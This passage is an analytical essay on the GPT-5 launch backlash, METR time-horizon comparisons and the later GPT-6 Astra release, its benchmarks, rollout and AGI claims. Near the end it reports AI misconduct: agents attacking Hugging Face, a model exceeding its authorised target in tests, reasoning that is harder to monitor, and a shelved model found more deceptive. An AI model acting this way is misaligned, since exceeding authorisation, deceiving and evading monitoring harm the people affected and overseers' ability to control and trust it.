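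The router doesn't explain all the complaints. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers also complained of worse performance. Those who used OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, chose the model themselves. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. GPT-5 did score noticeably higher than GPT-4 on benchmarks, but Falcon was describing how the model felt to use.

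Other complaints were about access. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models without notice, including models that people had built their work around. Some users suspected that OpenAI was saving money by routing their questions to cheaper models. Paying customers also objected to the limits on how often they could use the reasoning model.

The angriest complaints were about GPT-5's personality. Users found it cold, and some compared it to an "overworked secretary". *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." In another post, which received 10,000 upvotes, someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history".

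OpenAI had made part of this change on purpose. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. It trained GPT-5 to agree less readily, and the rate of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that such changes can make users less satisfied. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth may therefore have been objecting to something OpenAI considered an improvement. They still felt a real loss, and OpenAI had given them no time to prepare for it.

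By Sunday 10 August Altman had promised to bring back GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He also raised paying users' limit on reasoning to 3,000 messages a week and said that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. He wrote that removing models people relied on "was a mistake". GPT-4o returned for paying customers, and on 15 August OpenAI updated GPT-5 to make it warmer.

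Altman's Retina comparison did not hold for many users, who immediately wanted to go back to earlier models. He had said that he would never want to go back, and that may well have been true of him, but the comparison was about what GPT-5 would be like to use.

### What the prediction market measured

Critics often illustrated the disappointment with a drop in OpenAI's odds on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a longtime critic of the AI industry, reported that on launch night bettors cut OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour. He called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

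The price that fell measured how likely traders thought OpenAI was to come first at the end of the month, not how good they thought GPT-5 was. A close second place pays nothing in such a market, so traders who learn that a rival is slightly ahead will sell even if they admire the new model. Roytburg reported that one day trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting on Google's Gemini against GPT-5 in what she called a "popularity contest". The fall strongly suggests that traders had expected OpenAI to win and quickly changed their minds, but it is poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do, especially as Epoch AI's index ranked the model first of 136 at its release.

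### The favourable evidence

GPT-5 took first place narrowly, with an index score of 150 to Grok 4's 147. That gap equals about eleven weeks of progress at the pace since o1-preview. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* described GPT-5 as "roughly on par" with models from Google and Anthropic, whereas GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals.

But many early reviewers liked GPT-5. The developer Simon Willison, who had used it before release, called it his "new favourite model", competent and "occasionally impressive", but "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones. The BBC correspondent Marc Cieslak, who also had early access, considered it more an evolution than a revolution. Platformer's columnist, who had followed the backlash, still judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at programming and creative writing, and often faster.

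Programmers had the most to gain from GPT-5. Field reported that a version of it ranked first in the programming category of the most popular AI leaderboard, with Anthropic's Claude second. When she tried it herself, GPT-5 built a working interactive embroidery lesson, but also a puzzle game full of glitches. John Herrman wrote in *New York* magazine that casual users were unlikely to feel they had a completely different product, while people who used it to write software were more likely to notice a major change.

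GPT-5 was also cheaper to run for the results it gave. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning did better than o3 while producing 50% to 80% less text. The company gave free users a reasoning model for the first time. Altman wrote after the launch that GPT-5 was OpenAI's smartest model, but that "the main thing we pushed for" was usefulness and a price that many people could afford. That description fits the product fairly well and would have introduced it better than the Death Star image did.

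The press was harsher in the first week. After five days, Futurism collected verdicts, including Axios' view that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud". Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought the test results showed roughly the small improvements one would expect, and nothing "worthy of a vague Death Star meme". By 15 August, Field found that opinion had softened somewhat and more reviewers were acknowledging the gains in cost, speed and accuracy.

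### Altman's admission

On Thursday 14 August, a week after the launch, Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner with ten reporters at a restaurant in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described the invitation as a breath of fresh air, though also clearly damage control. Altman said that revenue from the API had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. The figure is his own and covers only two days, when some developers would have been trying the model out of curiosity, but they were paying to use it while ChatGPT's customers were complaining.

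He told the reporters that OpenAI had even better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them, a claim nobody outside the company could check. When asked whether he had grieved the loss of GPT-4o, he replied, "I had not an ounce of that." He thought "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. But he also said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model, and had not considered how attached some people were to the old ones.

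## Altman's defence of GPT-5 and the launch of GPT-6

### The slowdown dispute

GPT-5's poor reception soon led to a wider argument about AI. Critics reasoned that if the industry's most eagerly awaited model was only a modest improvement, the method used to build all such models might be reaching its limits.

Gary Marcus wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance, whereas GPT-5 was barely better than the month-old Grok 4. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and misread pictures, as he had expected. He blamed distribution shift, the tendency of systems that learn from examples to do badly on cases unlike those examples. Researchers at Arizona State University had just described step-by-step reasoning by language models as "a brittle mirage" outside their training data, and Marcus took this as confirmation. He argued that after half a trillion dollars of investment,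 it was time to drop the idea that scaling alone would lead to AGI and to try systems with explicit, partly symbolic models of the world.

GPT-5 was a poor test of that idea, because OpenAI had not tried to build the largest model it could. Altman said the company could have built "another giant model" but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it. Orion, the disappointing model that became GPT-4.5, was a better example for Marcus.

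Mowshowitz, who had defended GPT-5's abilities at the launch, agreed with critics that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model, and that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he denied that AI was slowing down. He argued that OpenAI had already released most of the gain since GPT-4 through GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and that the name "GPT-5" made people expect all of it at once. He quoted Peter Gostev, who had gone back to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Mowshowitz also noted that people in Washington were already calling GPT-5 a failure, and worried that a government that believed AI had stalled would not prepare for more capable systems.

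### Which jump was bigger

Altman went further than Mowshowitz, telling *Wired* in October 2025 that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he had expected the two jumps to be the same size.

METR's time horizons allow a rough check. The figures below come from the first version of its data, the only one that covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR gives the horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces the data, gives the release dates and the horizon for GPT-3, which it lists as davinci-002.

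| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Multiple of previous horizon | Days since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 36 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 minutes | 26 | 877 |

GPT-4's horizon of 324 seconds (5.4 minutes) is about 36 times GPT-3's 8.9 seconds, while GPT-5's 138 minutes is about 26 times GPT-4's. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was therefore bigger as a ratio, and Altman was wrong by that measure. He was right in minutes, since GPT-5 added 133 and GPT-4 only about five. But anything that grows by a steady percentage adds more each time, so the latest model would show the largest gain in minutes even if progress had slowed somewhat.

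On this measure, progress was no slower from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The horizon grew 36-fold (5.2 doublings) in the earlier period and 26-fold (4.7 doublings) in the later one, so it doubled about every 197 days and then about every 188 days.

The ranking of the two jumps is less certain than the table suggests, because GPT-4's horizon affects both ratios in opposite directions. The ratios are equal when

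$$h_4 = \sqrt{h_3 \, h_5} = \sqrt{0.148 \times 138} \approx 4.5 \text{ minutes}$$

where the subscripts stand for the three models and every horizon is in minutes. If GPT-4's true horizon is below 4.5 minutes, Altman's claim holds by ratio as well, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. METR later lowered its estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 214, which makes GPT-5's horizon 61 times as long. It did not re-estimate GPT-3, which would have needed large changes to the software that connects it to tools, so the newer version doesn't allow a fair comparison. It does lean Altman's way. On the other side, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes flatters GPT-5 more than GPT-4.

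The same data support Mowshowitz's explanation of the disappointment. METR put o3's time horizon at 94 minutes, so by April 2025 customers already had 4.1 of the 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 in August gained only the remaining 0.6. That person could reasonably find GPT-5 underwhelming while Altman, comparing it with GPT-4, called the advance enormous.

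None of this shows which jump felt bigger. Much of what impressed people about GPT-4 was that it could follow instructions and hold a conversation, which METR's tasks hardly measure.

### What Altman said about GPT-6

Altman was talking about GPT-6 within weeks of GPT-5's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reported that he wanted a shorter wait for it than for GPT-5, and that he expected memory to be the big breakthrough. The model was meant to remember a user's preferences, habits, ideology and tone of voice. Futurism suspected that he was trying to distract from the GPT-5 launch, which is plausible but doesn't affect whether he was right about GPT-6.

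In the *Wired* interview, Altman said that GPT-6 would be "significantly better" than GPT-5. He also forecast that GPT-6 or GPT-7 would provide more than a "glimmer" of AI doing scientific work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was the first model to give "a glimmer of AI doing new science", though so far only in "very tiny things".

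Altman was right about the timing. GPT-6 Astra came out just under 13 months after GPT-5, which had itself taken almost 29 months to follow GPT-4. His forecast about memory was less accurate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, concentrated on computer use, programming, science and professional work. The closest feature to memory was an experimental one for programmers, which lets the model keep searchable notes during a long job. This is useful, but it doesn't give the model knowledge of its user's habits and opinions.

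### How good GPT-6 Astra was

Astra was far enough ahead of GPT-5 to count as "significantly better" on almost any reading of that vague phrase. The table below also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, and Claude Fable 5.1, a rival from Anthropic. Most of the 2026 scores come from OpenAI itself.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
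| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | – | 7.8% | 62.7% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8%, later revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 42% (pro) | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | – | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the score rose from 10% with GPT-5 to 95% with GPT-6, but Sol had already reached 92.5%. Again, much of the improvement associated with a new model number had appeared earlier under other names. ARC-AGI-3 was the big exception.

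ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. OpenAI led with the higher score, 99.9%, which Astra achieved for about $19,000 with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

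The 99.9% is a real result, and OpenAI's customers can use the same features. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because software can raise other models' scores too. TNW noted that Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. With the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models.

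Marcus's claim that these models would keep failing in the same ways also looks much weaker after this result than it did in August 2025. The games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so a model that could only repeat patterns from its training should have done badly. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact shorthand of objects, rules and planned moves, which resembles the symbolic model of the world that Marcus had said such systems lacked. He can fairly reply that Astra is not a product of scaling alone, and that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

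Independent rankings were less favourable to OpenAI. On launch day, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with Sol and about five points behind Fable 5.1. The firm then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and on the new version Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53, six points ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Harder questions should separate strong models better, so the newer ranking is probably more informative. Still, Astra's advance over Sol was hardly overwhelming, since it appeared on only one version of the index.

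Astra cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for its rival Fable 5.1, though Astra's price per word was two and a half times Sol's. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it can't give the right one. That rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, which is still high.

### Reviews and revised scores

Willison, who had liked GPT-5, called Astra "a beast at security tasks" on launch day and noted that it beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. He also pointed out the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's announcement quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who described Astra as the "end of one era, start of another". TNW later judged the gains real but narrow.

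OpenAI damaged confidence in its figures by changing them after publication. TNW reported that Fortune had compared saved copies of the announcement and found five altered metrics. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI countered that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and none changed the overall picture of Astra. But OpenAI should have said what it had changed and why.

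Safety advocates objected that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, as OpenAI itself had disclosed. In *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Bao explained that they were alarmed because this kind of monitoring had revealed key details of an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that in a test modelled on the incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result does not remove the concern about monitoring, because Astra could still be harder to catch if it did misbehave.

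### The forecast about science

OpenAI published two results on prime numbers with the launch. The first concerns small gaps between primes. Mathematicians suspect that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, but no one has proved it. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The second result concerns unusually large gaps between primes. Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years.

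These results are more than a glimmer. Specialists had worked on both questions for years, and on the first question, Astra's contribution cut the bound by 54, compared with 6 for the previous improvement. So Altman's forecast came true with GPT-6, the earlier of the two models he had named.

Altman's forecast came true in mathematics, where a proof can be checked step by step. For the other sciences, the launch provided less evidence, mainly from benchmarks. Astra nearly tripled Sol's score on Terminal-Bench Science, from 22.4% to 64.6%. Its gains over Sol were much smaller on LifeSciBench, a biology test (59.9% to 60.3%), and on an internal test of medicinal chemistry (47.4% to 49.3%).

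### The "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the boldest claim of the launch when he ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios put in its headline. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his fuller, more hesitant remarks, in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he also said "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves.

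Altman seems to have taken a different view. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast, a few days before the launch, that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The source is a personal blog whose posts appear to be written by a bot, so the wording should be treated with caution. If the quotes are accurate, Altman dismissed the term just before his company used it to market a model. Either way, Brockman's claim shouldn't be attributed to Altman.

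Outside specialists mostly resisted the claim. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gathered responses from Australia. ARC Prize praised Astra as a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Brockman's claim also has little support under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra did slightly worse than Sol on a test run by Artificial Analysis and adapted from OpenAI's set of valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Astra took about half as many steps per task, which may explain the lower score. It did better than Sol on another test, which simulates projects lasting several weeks. Neither result comes close to showing that Astra outperforms people at most jobs.

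### The "messy" rollout

On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra only to organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, while subscribers had to wait. Astra was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to reach the level OpenAI calls "Critical", which was a serious reason for caution. Bao reported that the company had already delayed the model for weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

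The delay angered subscribers, especially those on the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models first. They filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints. Altman apologised within hours for a "messy" rollout, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. He said he hoped people would have Astra by the weekend but could not promise it. As compensation, OpenAI offered paying users one reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model, according to *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). By the morning of 5 September in China, Altman had announced that all the main paid plans had access through OpenAI's work and programming tools.

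Bao saw a pattern of heavy promotion, a chaotic launch and then an apology, and recalled Altman's admission about GPT-5. The comparison is fair to how the launches were organised, but customers were angry for different reasons. In 2025 OpenAI had replaced models they preferred with GPT-5, while in 2026 they couldn't get the new model soon enough. The complaints about Astra's rollout are therefore almost no evidence against the model.

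### After Astra

In September 2026 Altman also said that far more capable models would come soon, but it isn't clear which ones he meant. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. These reports don't show that GPT-6.1 was less capable than Altman had suggested, and customers couldn't judge its capability because it hadn't been released.

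GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and its first reviews were mixed. If it was one of the models Altman meant, he was right that it would come "soon", but those reviews give little support to his claim that it would be "far more capable".
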